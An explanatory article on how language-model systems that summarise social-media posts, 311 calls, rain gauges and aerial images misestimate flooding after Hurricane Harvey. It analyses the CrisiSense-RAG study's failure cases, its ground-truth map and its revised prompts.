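# How contrary reports and regional over-generalisation mislead language models that summarise crisis reports

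## How language models turn crisis reports into estimates

Crisis information synthesis means combining many reports about a disaster into one account or estimate. The reports can be social media posts, calls to a public line, instrument readings or photographs. The result can be a number, such as the share of a district that is under water, or a written summary for relief workers. Emergency staff did this work by hand for a long time. Researchers have recently built systems in which a large language model reads the reports and writes the estimate. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text.

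In *CrisiSense-RAG*, Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026) tested such a system on the flooding that Hurricane Harvey caused in Houston in 2017, and described two ways it misjudged a district. It could let one resident's contradicting report outweigh all the other evidence, or apply news about the whole region to a district that the news did not describe. Both are failures to weigh evidence, but part of the problem arises before the model writes anything, from what the sources contain and what the earlier steps discard.

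### Why responders want estimates early

Official damage assessment is slow because it relies on inspection. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must see damage and review documents before it treats the damage as validated, according to its *Preliminary Damage Assessment Guide* (2025). After a tornado, a team can often do a "windshield survey", recording damage from a moving car. Flood damage is less visible from the street and may require door-to-door visits. For a conventionally built house, FEMA draws the line between minor and major flood damage at the height of the electrical outlets in the living space. An inspector usually has to go inside to check that, and high water or a broken bridge may keep the inspector out of the neighbourhood.

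In the meantime, responders have to decide where to send boats and crews. FEMA uses computer models for this, including one that scores squares of the national map grid by combining data on the hazard with data on how vulnerable the area is. Such a model predicts where damage is likely, so posts and calls from residents are appealing because they can show where damage has already happened, often within minutes.

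### What each source can and cannot show

A good post includes an observation, a place and a time. *In Houston, pleas for help go out over social media* (Los Angeles Times, 2017) describes a resident named Hooey who spent a night of the storm calling 911, 311, the Coast Guard and police stations, only to have calls dropped or face waits of more than two hours. At 4:23 a.m. he posted on Twitter that his entire subdivision was under water, and gave his address. No call record would have contained that information. Most posts are much less informative. Many pass on news or sympathy from far away, and even an eyewitness can see only a limited number of streets.

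A system has to treat 911 and 311 calls differently. In the United States, 911 is for emergencies, while 311 is a city's line for other problems, such as missed rubbish collections and blocked drains. The Federal Communications Commission set up 311 in 1997 to keep routine calls from clogging 911 (Rainey, Pandian and colleagues, 2021, *Using 311-Call Data to Measure Flood Risk and Impacts*). A 911 call points to immediate danger, but when the lines jam, the number of calls answered depends on the call centre's capacity as well as on need. CBS News reported in *Houston emergency officials tell 911 callers not to hang up* that the city had processed 75,000 calls since Harvey hit, against a normal 8,000 to 9,000 a day. That figure excludes thousands of callers who never got through.

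Houston's 311 records usually include coordinates, which makes them easier to map than posts, but their categories are less helpful. Rainey and colleagues started with 77,600 requests from residents between late August and late October 2017. They kept seven categories that might relate to the storm, dropped calls that they could not match to a plot of land, and ended with 19,680 calls from residential plots. Only 18% of these were categorised as "flooding", while 42% were requests to collect storm debris. Searching for flood calls alone would miss most storm-related calls, but a wider search also brings in leaks unrelated to rising water. The calls can also reveal unexpected problems. Hersher (2017), reporting for the US broadcaster NPR, found about 40 from Houston residents who smelled chemicals in their neighbourhoods during and after the storm.

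Calling is voluntary, and Rainey and colleagues warn that an area without calls may still have flooded. Some areas have no calls because they lie outside the city, where residents have no reason to call its 311 line. Xiao and colleagues studied about 207 ZIP codes (US postal districts), but the 311 records they used covered 125, in and around the city.

Instrument readings and aerial photographs also have gaps. A rain gauge measures rainfall at one point, so it misses water that arrives from upstream, such as the controlled reservoir release that flooded about 4,000 more homes during Harvey. A gauge can also record 0.0 inches on a sunny day while the streets around it are still under water. Xiao and colleagues had to add an instruction to their system because the model took such readings to mean that no flood had occurred. Aerial photographs show roofs, debris and standing water over a wide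 area, but they cannot show a soaked ground floor, and aircraft often fly only after the water has begun to recede. According to FEMA, weather, flight bans and the size of the affected area can also delay or spoil the images.

### From raw reports to an estimate

Most systems process these materials in similar steps. The Houston system is a useful example because its makers published counts for several of the steps.

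**Collecting.** The system gathers posts by keyword, area and date, and adds any available call records and readings. Places that send nothing are missing from the collected file, so a district with no electricity can look the same as one with no damage. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026), a study conducted with the United Nations Development Programme after the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, covered only Türkiye because the researchers could get so little social media data from Syria.

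Xiao and colleagues filtered about 24 million tweets down to about 458,000, or 1.9%. They removed retweets, which made up 57% of the total, then kept posts with words such as "flood" or "rescue" and discarded spam and off-topic material. Removing copies stops one observation from being counted a thousand times, but it does not catch a hundred people who each reword the same news story, and they can be mistaken for a hundred witnesses. Keyword lists also miss genuine reports, since a person can describe water on the stairs without using any word on the list. In the Türkiye study, a language model found requests for help much better than keyword matching did, mainly because the keywords missed so many.

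Fewer than 1% of tweets carry a geotag (machine-readable coordinates). Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, add that geotags can be wrong and that users may be writing from outside the disaster area. Systems therefore infer a report's location from street names, landmarks and neighbourhoods in the text. But a place name alone does not show how large an area the report covers. "Flooding on the interstate" may refer to one underpass or thirty kilometres of road.

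**Retrieving.** Reading several hundred thousand posts afresh for every district would be slow and costly. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation instead: they first search the collection for items relevant to a question, and the language model then answers from those items. The Houston system ran two searches for each ZIP code. One looked for exact words. The other turned every text into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and looked for near neighbours. To merge the two ranked lists, the system gave each item a score:

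score = 1/(60 + rank in the word search) + 1/(60 + rank in the meaning search)

An item ranked third in both lists scores 2/63 (about 0.032), which puts it ahead of an item ranked first in one list and thirtieth in the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/90 (about 0.028). Another model then reordered the top 20 candidates by comparing each one directly with the question.

The model received about 20 tweets for each ZIP code. Nearly all of them (99.7%) contained a disaster keyword, but only 60% named a place, so the wording of the other 40% gave no sign of where they applied. The ranking also favours tweets that resemble the question, whether or not they are reliable. A post that names the district will tend to rank high regardless of how much of the district its author saw.

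**Reasoning.** The model next has to turn a few remarks into a percentage, which requires a denominator. Xiao and colleagues gave their system the example that 50 flooded homes reported in a neighbourhood of around 500 means about 10% damage. Posts seldom mention the total number of homes, so the model has to guess it. It can't use the share of posts that report flooding instead, because the search selected posts about flooding. All twenty posts could report flooding when only part of the district is under water.

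Text and images may disagree because they date from different days. The Houston system combined their estimates using fixed rules. If photographs from after the peak showed the water receding, it took the flood estimate from the text alone, which kept later pictures of dry streets from overriding early reports of high water. For damage, it took the higher of the text and image estimates, so one inflated estimate was enough to inflate the result.

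In the last step, the model outputs a number or a written report. A figure of 40% looks the same whether it is based on twenty local witnesses or none. A written report can explain its basis, but fluent sentences can also hide gaps in the evidence. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares model-written and human situation reports, which are dated, attributed documents that tell relief organisations about needs, actions and key figures. It warns that a report that appears complete but lacks operational content could misdirect scarce resources.

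### From sorting posts to writing reports

Early systems did only a small part of this. *CrisisFake* (2026) traces the field back to work on extracting facts from crisis messages, sorting them into classes and grouping similar ones, first with hand-designed features and then with neural networks. Language models later took over these tasks and others. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists uses that include deciding whether a post concerns a disaster, finding its location, estimating severity, and writing summaries and full reports.

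In 2024 it was still common for models to process one message at a time. In *LLM-Assisted Crisis Management*, Otal and Canbaz (2024) fine-tuned the open models Llama 2 and Mistral to recognise and classify emergencies, using 500 tweets about the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye and more than 25,000 messages from other disasters. In the 911 service they designed, software transcribes the call, identifies the type of emergency, its urgency and its location, and suggests instructions to the dispatcher. The model has no direct contact with the caller. A mistake at this stage affects one call, and a person on the line can correct it.

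A year later, Belcastro and colleagues combined sorting and writing in one system. It used BERT, an older kind of language model suited to classification, to label each post by type, topic, emotion and place. GPT-4 then wrote separate reports for the press, the police, medical crews and others. They considered retrieval unnecessary for small collections, which fit whole into the model's input, but essential for large ones. They judged the reports by measures such as coherence and by assessments from automated tools and field experts, rather than against a record of the damage.

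Pipelines of this sort tend to treat every post as equally believable once it has a label. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026) criticise this in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* and propose a system that compares each post with an independent US Geological Survey estimate of how strongly the earthquake struck that location. A language model scores the post's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that score from 0 to 100. The system then splits the posts into four groups, by high or low plausibility and high or low confidence, and writes a report for each. Using more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes, the researchers tested whether the scores varied and whether the reports differed, but not whether the reports were more accurate. They also warn that a post may differ from the official estimate and still be right,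 because damage can be very local and estimates can lag behind events.

### The two errors

That warning applies to the contrary-report error, which is giving one contradicting report far more weight than it warrants. In Millbrook, an invented riverside district of 4,000 homes, eight callers on five streets report water indoors, and one person posts, "No flooding here in Millbrook." The system estimates that 2% of the district is under water. The post may be true of its author's street, and it is fair evidence that some of Millbrook is dry, but it doesn't disprove the eight reports from other streets.

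A contrary report, meaning one that contradicts most of the other evidence, can also be right about the whole district. Suppose the eight callers had seen no water and were all repeating one mistaken broadcast. The person in Millbrook would then be the only witness, and the low estimate would be reasonable. The error is therefore in how much weight the model gives the contrary report, and a system that discarded all such reports would sometimes discard its best evidence.

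Regional over-generalisation means assigning to one area an impact that people reported for a wider region or for a few other places. For example, posts might describe "the whole valley under water", with photographs from two towns on the river. Nobody has posted from Hillside, a suburb on higher ground, and the system estimates that 70% of Hillside is under water when the true figure is 10%. Using the regional posts was reasonable because there were no local ones, but the system treated them as a description of Hillside when they supported only a cautious guess with a wide margin of error.

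Both errors are more likely when few of the retrieved posts mention the district. If only one post in twenty does, the model can easily give it too much weight, and if none does, the model bases its estimate on news from elsewhere.

### How researchers measure the errors

Researchers check estimates against ground truth, the record they accept as correct for the purpose. The Houston study checked two quantities. Flood extent is the percentage of an area's surface that was under water. Damage severity, as the study defines it, is the average share of building value destroyed across all buildings in the area. Flood extent can be high while damage severity stays near zero if the water mainly covers parkland.

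Ground truth can contain errors too. Federal flood payments, for example, may not capture all of Harvey's damage. Rainey and colleagues found that more than half of the storm-related 311 calls came from properties with neither a flood insurance claim nor a federal assistance claim. Some of those homes were probably undamaged, but others had no insurance or never applied for assistance.

The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates and the true values. Suppose a system estimates flood extents of 20%, 50% and 10% for three districts where the recorded values are 30%, 45% and 40%. The estimates are off by 10, 5 and 30 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is (10 + 5 + 30)/3 = 15 percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a drop from 40% to 10% is 30 percentage points, though it is three quarters in relative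 terms.

The score ignores direction, so a false alarm counts as much as a missed flood of the same size. It also hides rare large misses, the form both errors tend to take. If nine of ten districts have 5% of their surface under water and the tenth has 60%, a system that answers 5% every time has a mean absolute error of only 5.5 percentage points, even though it missed the one district that needed boats.

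## Two failed flood estimates in a study of Hurricane Harvey

In early 2026 Xiao and colleagues released the first version of CrisiSense-RAG, which they have since revised. They illustrated its main errors with two flood estimates that were off by 57 and 46 percentage points. For each estimate they printed some of the evidence, the model's explanation and the correct value according to a federal flood map. They also published their full instructions to the model. Readers can use this material to partly trace each error to its cause.

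### What the model had to work with

The system had to estimate the peak flood extent and the damage in each of 207 ZIP codes between August 25 and September 1, 2017. It could draw on 458,453 tweets, 26,107 Houston 311 records, 330 readings from 15 rain gauges and 3,507 aerial image tiles. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had written a caption for every tile so that the text search could find the images. The system also looked up the average loss that FEMA had verified in each ZIP code after disasters between 2010 and 2016.

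The tweet filter could remove useful reports. To exclude song lyrics, politics and sport, Xiao and colleagues blocked any tweet containing words such as "love", "heart" or "tears". This would remove a resident's tweet about water in the kitchen if it mentioned tears, but keep a tweet denying any flooding because it contains the word "flooded".

The photographs were taken on August 31, three or four days after the peak, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the system's rule of preferring text to later pictures in their instructions. They told the model to "TRUST THE TEXT" if residents reported water and the pictures showed none, and to ignore the image captions when estimating flood extent. But they contradicted this in the answer form, where they requested an extent based on "Imagery + Water Reports".

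The prompts also presented tweets as local when they might not be. The system always gave the model 20 tweets under a heading that called them relevant to the ZIP code under study, and it put that ZIP code in front of each one. A tweet about another city would therefore be labelled "ZIP 77494" if that was the ZIP code under study. In the runs that used images or captions, Xiao and colleagues added that all the text was "pre-filtered and RELEVANT to the queried location/time". The search could not guarantee this, since it took the 20 best matches even if none of them was local.

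The instructions for those runs included a worked example in which a resident of ZIP code 77002 reports "Water entering my living room!", a later photograph shows clear roads, and the correct answer is a high flood extent for the ZIP code. The researchers wanted to teach the model about receding water, but the example also showed it how to base an estimate for a whole ZIP code on one household's report.

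### Average errors across 207 ZIP codes

Xiao and colleagues tested three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba. These are the mean absolute errors for flood extent, in percentage points:

| Model | Text only | Text and image captions | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.40 | 28.35 | 26.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.94 | 10.94 | 11.11 |
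| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.79 | 18.09 | 22.70 |

The search step was the same for every model, so all three should have received the same tweets, but Gemini's text-only error was about 2.6 times Llama's. Most of that gap must come from how the models turned the evidence into a number. Adding images made little difference to Gemini's and Llama's errors but clearly increased Qwen's. For damage severity, which the researchers could check in only 139 ZIP codes, the errors were closer together, between 16.47 and 21.65 points.

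The researchers describe all of these results as operationally useful. This claim is hard to judge because they did not compare the models with a simple alternative, such as guessing the same percentage everywhere. An average error of 11 points would be much less impressive if most flood extents lay between 20 and 40% than if they ranged evenly from 0 to 90%.

### ZIP code 77061: one resident's denial

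ZIP code 77061 is in southeast Houston, around Hobby Airport. According to the federal map, 57.3% of it was under water at the peak, but the system estimated 0.5%.

Xiao and colleagues print three of the 20 tweets that the system retrieved. Two are general ("Historic flooding in Houston area" and "Hurricane Harvey damage"). In the third, a resident wrote "It's not flooded in my zip code 77061" and added that the household had been without power since Saturday. Twitter encodes the posting time in each tweet's ID number, which dates this one to about 6:20 p.m. on Monday, August 28, during the peak of the flood.

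The model's explanation described this tweet as a "direct, on-the-ground report" and concluded that widespread flooding had not occurred in the ZIP code. The model found no other tweets or 311 calls that contradicted the resident. The printed explanation leaves out the power cut, which doesn't prove that the area flooded but may explain why no neighbours contradicted the resident.

Retrieval probably caused much of the failure. The word search matched the number 77061 exactly, so it favoured posts that included the ZIP code, which few people type out. HoustonProperties' *Houston 77061 Zip Code Guide* places Glenbrook Valley and Garden Villas in 77061, and someone posting from there would more naturally name the neighbourhood or the street. Xiao and colleagues relied on the meaning search to find such posts, but they do not describe giving it a list of the places in each ZIP code.

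The system also retrieved no 311 calls, although 77061 is in Houston and many calls came from that part of the city. Sims Bayou runs along the northern edge of the airport district, according to the City of Houston's *Greater Hobby Area* (2021). Rainey and colleagues counted 2,294 residential plots with at least one storm-related call in the bayou's watershed. The watershed extends well beyond the ZIP code, but it would be surprising if none of those calls came from 77061.

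The query ended on September 1, but the system gave the model a rain reading of 0.0 inches from September 10. *Immediate Report* (Lindner, 2017), a memo from the county's flood control agency, lists 37.2 inches over four days at the gauge where Sims Bayou crosses Telephone Road. Totals across the county ranged from 25 to 47 inches, so any nearby gauge would have shown more than two feet of rain on the right dates. The zero may have done no harm, because of the instruction about such late readings. But a correct reading would have given the model strong evidence against an estimate of 0.5%. All four cases that Xiao and colleagues print, including two successes, have the same September 10 zero and no 311 calls, which suggests a fault in the system's data handling.

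The prompt's labels can't explain this failure. If the model had relied on them, it would have treated "Historic flooding in Houston area" as a report from 77061 and reported a contradiction rather than none. It evidently distinguished the tweet that named the ZIP code from those that did not, which was sensible. It then made the mistake of treating one person's view as a survey of several square miles. The living-room example may have encouraged this, but the researchers did not test the system without it.

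The study describes the tweet as having overridden regional evidence of historic flooding, and here the regional evidence was the better guide. That conclusion depends on the federal map used as ground truth, which could also be wrong.

### How FEMA mapped the water

The map is a grid that FEMA published in November 2017, giving the water depth for every three-metre square. FEMA (2023) explains in the archived description that the grid was based on high-water marks, the lines of mud and seeds that a flood leaves on walls and trees and that surveyors measure afterwards. Analysts joined neighbouring marks into triangles and assumed that the water surface was flat across each one. They then subtracted the height of the ground from the height of the water to get the depth.

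If three marks stand at 12.0, 12.6 and 13.2 metres above sea level, the water surface in the middle of the triangle they form is at their average, 12.6 metres. If the ground there is at 12.4 metres, the map shows 20 centimetres of water. Xiao and colleagues used the grid to calculate what share of each ZIP code was under water. They do not say how deep the water had to be to count, which matters because much of this flood was shallow.

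FEMA checked the data for dips, spikes, duplicates and unrealistic measurements, and replaced a faulty section of the ground heights with coarser data. The description gives no accuracy figure. An earlier study of social media posts about Harvey, *Flood severity mapping from Volunteered Geographic Information by interpreting water level* (2020), also used the grid for comparison. It calls the grid "modeled inundation" and warns that no exact ground truth exists for such posts.

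High-water marks are sparse. The Harris County Flood Control District recorded them at more than 500 locations, in a county of about 1,800 square miles. The US Geological Survey (USGS) collected another 2,123, but these were spread over 22 Texas counties and three Louisiana parishes. A ZIP code may contain only a handful of marks, and the map's values everywhere else depend on the triangles.

The marks are also imprecise. Gutenson, Tavakoly and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of estimated flood exposure and consequences*, studied the Clear Creek watershed south of Houston, where the USGS rated 53% of its marks as poor, 34% as fair and 13% as good. The average uncertainty was 9 centimetres in either direction. On flat land that falls by one metre per kilometre, a 9-centimetre error in the water level moves the edge of the flood by 90 metres.

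Computer simulations of the flood are no more exact. *Inunda* (2026) presents a high-resolution simulator whose peak depths were off by an average of 0.67 metres at 813 USGS marks in the Harris County area, and most of the other models in the comparison did worse. The same marks would not be a fair test of FEMA's grid, because analysts built it from marks like these and it should agree with them even if it is wrong between them.

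The grid may also miss flooding that didn't come from a river or bayou. All the marks in the Clear Creek study recorded river or coastal flooding. In Houston, however, Rainey and colleagues found that 56% of the plots with storm-related 311 calls were outside FEMA's mapped floodplains. In *Hindcast of pluvial, fluvial, and coastal flood damage in Houston, Texas*, Sebastian, Bader and colleagues (2021) simulated Harvey, including flooding from local rainfall. Their model produced much larger total losses than a depth grid from FEMA's preliminary damage assessment. That depth grid may be the same grid discussed here or an earlier version of it.

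Despite these weaknesses, the estimate of 0.5% for 77061 is not believable, because Lindner reports that water reached the second storey of some buildings near Hobby Airport. If the grid misses rain-fed flooding, the true extent was probably above 57.3%, which would make the system's error even larger than the study reports.

### Could the resident's street have been dry?

The resident may still have described their own surroundings accurately, since about 43% of 77061 stayed dry even on FEMA's map. Homes on flooded land can also stay dry, because their floors are usually higher than the ground around them. Lindner estimated soon after the storm that nearly 70% of Harris County's land had been under up to 1.5 feet of water, but that only about 10% of its buildings had flooded. Community Impact (2018), a local news outlet, reported that his agency's final count was 154,170 flooded homes. That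 was 9 to 12% of the county's buildings.

The figure for land is less certain. A fact sheet from the Harris County Office of Homeland Security and Emergency Management (2017) put 80% of the county under *at least* 1.5 feet of water, which conflicts with the earlier estimate. Whichever figure is closer, most residents could truthfully say that their home had not flooded, even though most of the county was under water.

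*Glenbrook Valley, Sims Bayou & Harvey* reports that the bayou stayed within its banks at Glenbrook Valley, which is in 77061. This is weak evidence, because the writer, Searcy, is an estate agent with an interest in the neighbourhood's reputation, and heavy rain can flood a street even when a bayou doesn't overflow. Still, the tweet and the map could both be roughly right, since the resident may have been thinking of homes, or of a few familiar streets, while the map measures land.

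### ZIP code 77494: news from somewhere else

ZIP code 77494 is around Katy, a separate city west of Houston. The system estimated a flood extent of 75%, but FEMA's map shows 28.7%.

None of the four tweets that Xiao and colleagues print is about Katy. One reports historic flooding in the Houston area, another refers to a 1,000-year flood, and a third says that Harvey "destroyed a lot". In the fourth, the writer had "no words" for the damage they had seen in Bellaire, a small city well to the east of Katy. That tweet was probably a good report about Bellaire, where damage was reported at more than a quarter of homes, according to the Real Estate Center at Texas A&M University.

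According to the model's explanation, no report named 77494, but such pervasive reports strongly indicated a significant impact on any ZIP code in Harris County. Some impact was a fair inference, but the printed tweets give no reason to estimate 75% rather than 20% or 40%.

The system retrieved no 311 calls for 77494 either, but this time the lack of calls was probably no guide to flooding there. Xiao and colleagues don't list the 125 ZIP codes in their 311 records, so 77494 may or may not be one of them. The ZIP code has a Katy address, which suggests that most residents had no reason to call Houston's line. Rainey and colleagues found only seven residential plots with a storm-related call in the watershed of Barker Reservoir, also on the western side of Houston, although Lindner described widespread flooding of homes and streets within the reservoir's pool.

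The study counted tweets that named any place, so its count would not have revealed the problem. It would have included the Bellaire tweet even though the question was about Katy.

The prompt may have done more harm here than in 77061. According to the prompt template, the model received the Bellaire tweet with "ZIP 77494" in front of it and a statement that it was relevant. The model did not take the label literally, since its output included a note that no report named the ZIP code, but the statement of relevance could still have made regional news look like local evidence. Xiao and colleagues also instructed the model to consider the proportion of reports that mentioned damage when estimating damage that reports described as widespread without giving numbers. That proportion is bound to be high among tweets that the search selected for their subject. If the model applied the same method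 to flood extent, it would tend to produce numbers like 75%.

The system found six image tiles for 77494, and its visual analysis showed no active flooding. Following the rule about trusting text, the system then discarded this evidence. The tiles were the evidence most likely to have come from the right place, because the system looks inside the ZIP code first and widens the search, to 5 kilometres for example, only if it finds too few. The pictures were taken too late to prove that the peak was low, but they were still a reason to choose a lower number than tweets about other places suggested.

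Errors in FEMA's map might explain part of the gap. If the map leaves out shallow rainwater, the true extent was above 28.7% and the estimate was less wrong than it appears. But the estimate would be correct only if the map were 46 percentage points too low, and there is no evidence of an error that large in 77494.

One of the study's successes suggests that the system was largely guessing. For ZIP code 77447 it again had no local reports and relied on regional tweets, including one with the words "Houston braces for impact". It estimated 25%, close to the map's 30.5%, and Xiao and colleagues call this "Precise Regional Inference". If the system had swapped this estimate with its 75% for 77494, it would have missed by less than 4 points for 77494 and by more than 44 for 77447. The printed tweets give no reason for the two ZIP codes to get such different estimates.

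The other success has a similar weakness. The system estimated 60% for ZIP code 77067, where the map gives 59.5%, mainly because tweets mentioned a hurricane relief centre there. A relief centre suggests that people nearby needed help, but it also needs a usable building that people can reach, so organisers might well choose a place that escaped the worst of the water.

Changing how much weight the model gives regional news would not fix both failures. More weight would have improved the estimate for 77061, where the region's flooding was a better guide than the resident's tweet, but worsened the estimate for 77494.

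### How often the system makes these errors

Xiao and colleagues call the two failures representative and list a third type of error, in which the model mistakes ordinary rivers or ponds for floodwater. They do not explain how they chose the cases, say which of the three models produced them, or count how many of the 207 estimates each type of error affected. The two cases show that the errors happen with real posts and that the model can generate plausible explanations for them. Those explanations are limited evidence about the cause, because a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced its estimate.

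The average errors don't show how often such failures occur either. A miss of 56.8 points in one ZIP code adds only 0.27 points to an average over 207. With images included, Llama's average error of 11.11 points allows at most 40 misses that large, and Gemini's 26.98 points allows at most 98. The actual numbers could be far lower, and some large misses could have other causes. The researchers have released their code and data, so others could rerun the system, read the explanations behind the largest misses and count how many rely on a single contrary report or on news from elsewhere.

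## What changed when the Houston system was revised

Xiao and colleagues later revised the paper and the system. They replaced the rainfall data, rewrote the instructions and tested a mostly new set of models. For the one model in both versions, the average error in flood extent fell by about half. But some of the new instructions guard against the contrary-report error by building regional over-generalisation into the prompt. Nobody could have written those instructions before knowing how the storm turned out.

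### Treating regional news as local evidence

The new text-only instructions rank tweets and 311 calls from the ZIP code itself as the best evidence, followed by peak rainfall, tweets about flooding in the region, and the area's history of flood insurance claims. That order is sensible, but the instructions then give the regional tweets more weight. Under the heading "REGIONAL HARVEY TWEETS ARE LOCAL EVIDENCE", Xiao and colleagues told the model that phrases such as "flooding in Houston area" show that flooding occurred in every ZIP code in Harris County. If the model sees such a tweet, it must estimate flood extent at 15% or more. It also cannot answer 0% for flood extent or damage if any tweet mentions Harvey flooding in Houston or the county, or if the ZIP code had at least 20 inches of rain.

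Almost every ZIP code would meet these conditions. The search still supplies 20 tweets per ZIP code, and general news about flooding in Houston is easy to find among them. Lindner's lowest rainfall total for the county was 25 inches, so if the rainfall figure in the prompt is a storm total, the whole county meets the rainfall condition too. In practice, the rules set a minimum of about 15% everywhere.

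That minimum would have ruled out the 0.5% estimate for ZIP code 77061, which the model based on one resident's denial. The ban on zero alone would have allowed it. But an estimate of 15% would still have been 42 points too low, instead of 57. The ranking also puts a tweet from the ZIP code above regional news, so the denial would still have received the highest weight. The rules limit how far a contrary report can pull an estimate down, but they don't help the model judge how much of a ZIP code one resident can see.

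There is no matching maximum to prevent overestimates like the one for 77494. The instructions may even encourage them by describing "catastrophic uniform flooding" across the metropolitan area. On the federal map, flood extent varied widely, from 28.7% to 72.3% across the eight ZIP codes that the two versions use as examples.

The original prompt put the ZIP code under study in front of every tweet. The revised prompt addresses this fault by labelling tweets either "Verified ZIP" or "Content Relevant", so the model can tell local posts from regional ones. But the prompt also includes a note above the list that the regional tweets confirm flooding in "this ZIP", which removes much of the benefit. The instructions for runs with images still include the living-room example and the old assurance that all the text is relevant.

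A similar problem affects damage. The text-only instructions suggest that "water in living room" means roughly 15 to 30% damage, which is plausible for that house. But damage severity is averaged over all buildings, including dry ones. If 50 of 500 homes flood and each loses 20% of its value, the average loss across all 500 is 2%. The original text-only instructions had the model compare the number of damaged buildings with the total, but the new ones omit that step.

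### Rules that depend on knowing the outcome

The system appeals to emergency managers mainly because it needs no training on earlier floods. But these instructions give the model part of the answer, since nobody could have known during the storm that 15% was a safe minimum for every ZIP code in the county.

The rule suits Harvey because the flooding was so widespread, but it could do real harm in a more ordinary flood. If a river floods three of a county's ten districts and news outlets report "flooding in the county", the model has to assign at least 15% to every district, including the seven dry ones. Even if its estimates for the three flooded districts are exactly right, its mean absolute error is at least 7 × 15/10 = 10.5 percentage points, and emergency staff have seven false alarms to check.

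The rainfall rule is easier to defend. Gauges give readings during a storm, and 20 inches of rain on flat, built-up land will nearly always flood something. Developers could use that rule elsewhere after checking it against other storms. The rule about regional tweets would need a different minimum for each disaster, and responders would have to know roughly how widespread the flooding was to choose it.

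Xiao and colleagues wrote the revised system's rules for Harvey and tested them on the same storm, so the results can't show how well the rules work in general.

### Why one model's error halved

Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from text alone, estimated flood extent across 207 ZIP codes with a mean absolute error of 28.40 percentage points in the first version and 13.86 in the revision. The uncertainty range for the first figure was 25.65 to 31.15, so the improvement is much too large to be due to chance in the sampling of ZIP codes.

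The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because the evidence changed along with the instructions. The revised system uses peak rainfall from the county's gauge network instead of the late zero readings. Both of its printed successes include readings from three gauges and 20 calls to 311, a source missing from all the cases in the first version. The tweet labels and the background information on past floods also changed. Better rainfall and call data could account for much of the gain even if the 15% rule had no effect. Xiao and colleagues also changed how the system combines text with images, but that can't explain an improvement in runs without images.

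A comparison within the revised results gives a rough idea of how much the text-only rules contributed. The researchers tested four models on the 110 ZIP codes that had aerial images, using different combinations of sources. These are the mean absolute errors for flood extent, in percentage points:

| Model | Text only | Text and image captions | All sources except tweets | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
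| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.88 | 12.54 | 17.42 | 12.98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.10 | 11.50 | 17.70 | 11.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22.06 | 22.93 | 27.10 | 19.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.48 | 18.41 | 14.68 | 8.86 |

The runs with captions used the other set of instructions, which omits the 15% minimum and the ban on zero and tells the model to ignore the captions when estimating flood extent. If the model followed that instruction, the first two columns mostly compare two sets of instructions applied to the same text. The differences are all smaller than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better without the minimum. This evidence is indirect, because the captions may have had some influence and both sets of runs included the note about regional tweets, but it suggests that the 15% rule was not the main reason for the 14.5-point improvement.

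The revised prompt and data did not make every model accurate. Qwen 3.5 missed by 22.06 points on text alone, whereas the older Qwen 2.5 had missed by 16.79 in the first version, on a larger set of ZIP codes. Llama 3.3, which had missed by 10.94 points with the original prompt and data, is not among the four models in the table. Gemini's first result may have been so poor partly because the original prompt worked badly with it. The revised prompt newly forbids answering zero and dismissing regional tweets as "too general". Xiao and colleagues may have added these rules because they had seen Gemini do both, but this is a guess.

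### What happened without tweets

Removing tweets from the full system raised its flood-extent error by 4.44 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.82 for GPT-5-mini, 6.59 for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.46 for Qwen 3.5. Tweets were therefore useful on average, even though both of the original errors began with tweets that misled the models.

The experiment can't show which tweets were useful, because it removed all of them at once. Local reports of water may account for most of the benefit. Alternatively, regional tweets may have helped simply by pushing estimates up in a county where most places flooded, in which case they would be much less useful in a patchier flood. Removing only the tweets labelled "Content Relevant" would help separate these explanations. To study the contrary-report error, the researchers would have to remove only the reports that contradict the rest.

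Removing tweets affected the damage estimates differently. The error fell from 14.47 to 12.06 points for GPT-5-mini and from 12.31 to 10.93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, barely changed for Gemini 3 Flash, and rose from 11.23 to 13.19 for Qwen 3.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so none of these differences is conclusive. The two improvements would be consistent with models reading dramatic posts as signs of widespread damage. According to Xiao and colleagues, most of the useful information on damage came from 311 calls and records of past floods.

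### ZIP code 77040: a contrary tweet that did no harm

In one of the revised paper's successes, GPT-5-mini received a tweet from ZIP code 77040 saying that water "didn't settle here", which could have caused the contrary-report error. The system still estimated a flood extent of 45.1%, exactly the value on the federal map.

Here there was much more evidence of flooding to weigh against the tweet than there was against the denial in 77061. Other posts described White Oak Bayou overflowing and water on a freeway, and residents had made 311 calls about flooding, drainage and storm debris. Aerial images showed sediment and debris left by the water. The tweet also contradicted this evidence less directly, since water can flood a street and then drain away without settling.

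It was probably out of date as well. Its ID number dates it to about 11:20 p.m. on Saturday, August 26, just before the two days that the system's instructions define as the peak. The tweet that Xiao and colleagues cite for flooding on the freeway is older still, from about 6:30 a.m. on August 25, the day Harvey made landfall, so neither tweet can describe the peak. The prompt template supplies each tweet's ID and text but no date, and the instructions for runs with images describe all the text as posted during the event. The model would have had to decode the ID numbers to notice the problem. A report can look contrary only because it describes an earlier stage of the flood.

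The tweet may have had some effect after all. The text analysis alone gave 35%, about 10 points too low, and the images gave 60%. The model's explanation mentions posts about water going down as a reason for a moderate estimate. Without rerunning the system with the tweet removed, nobody can tell whether it lowered the text estimate before the images raised the final one.

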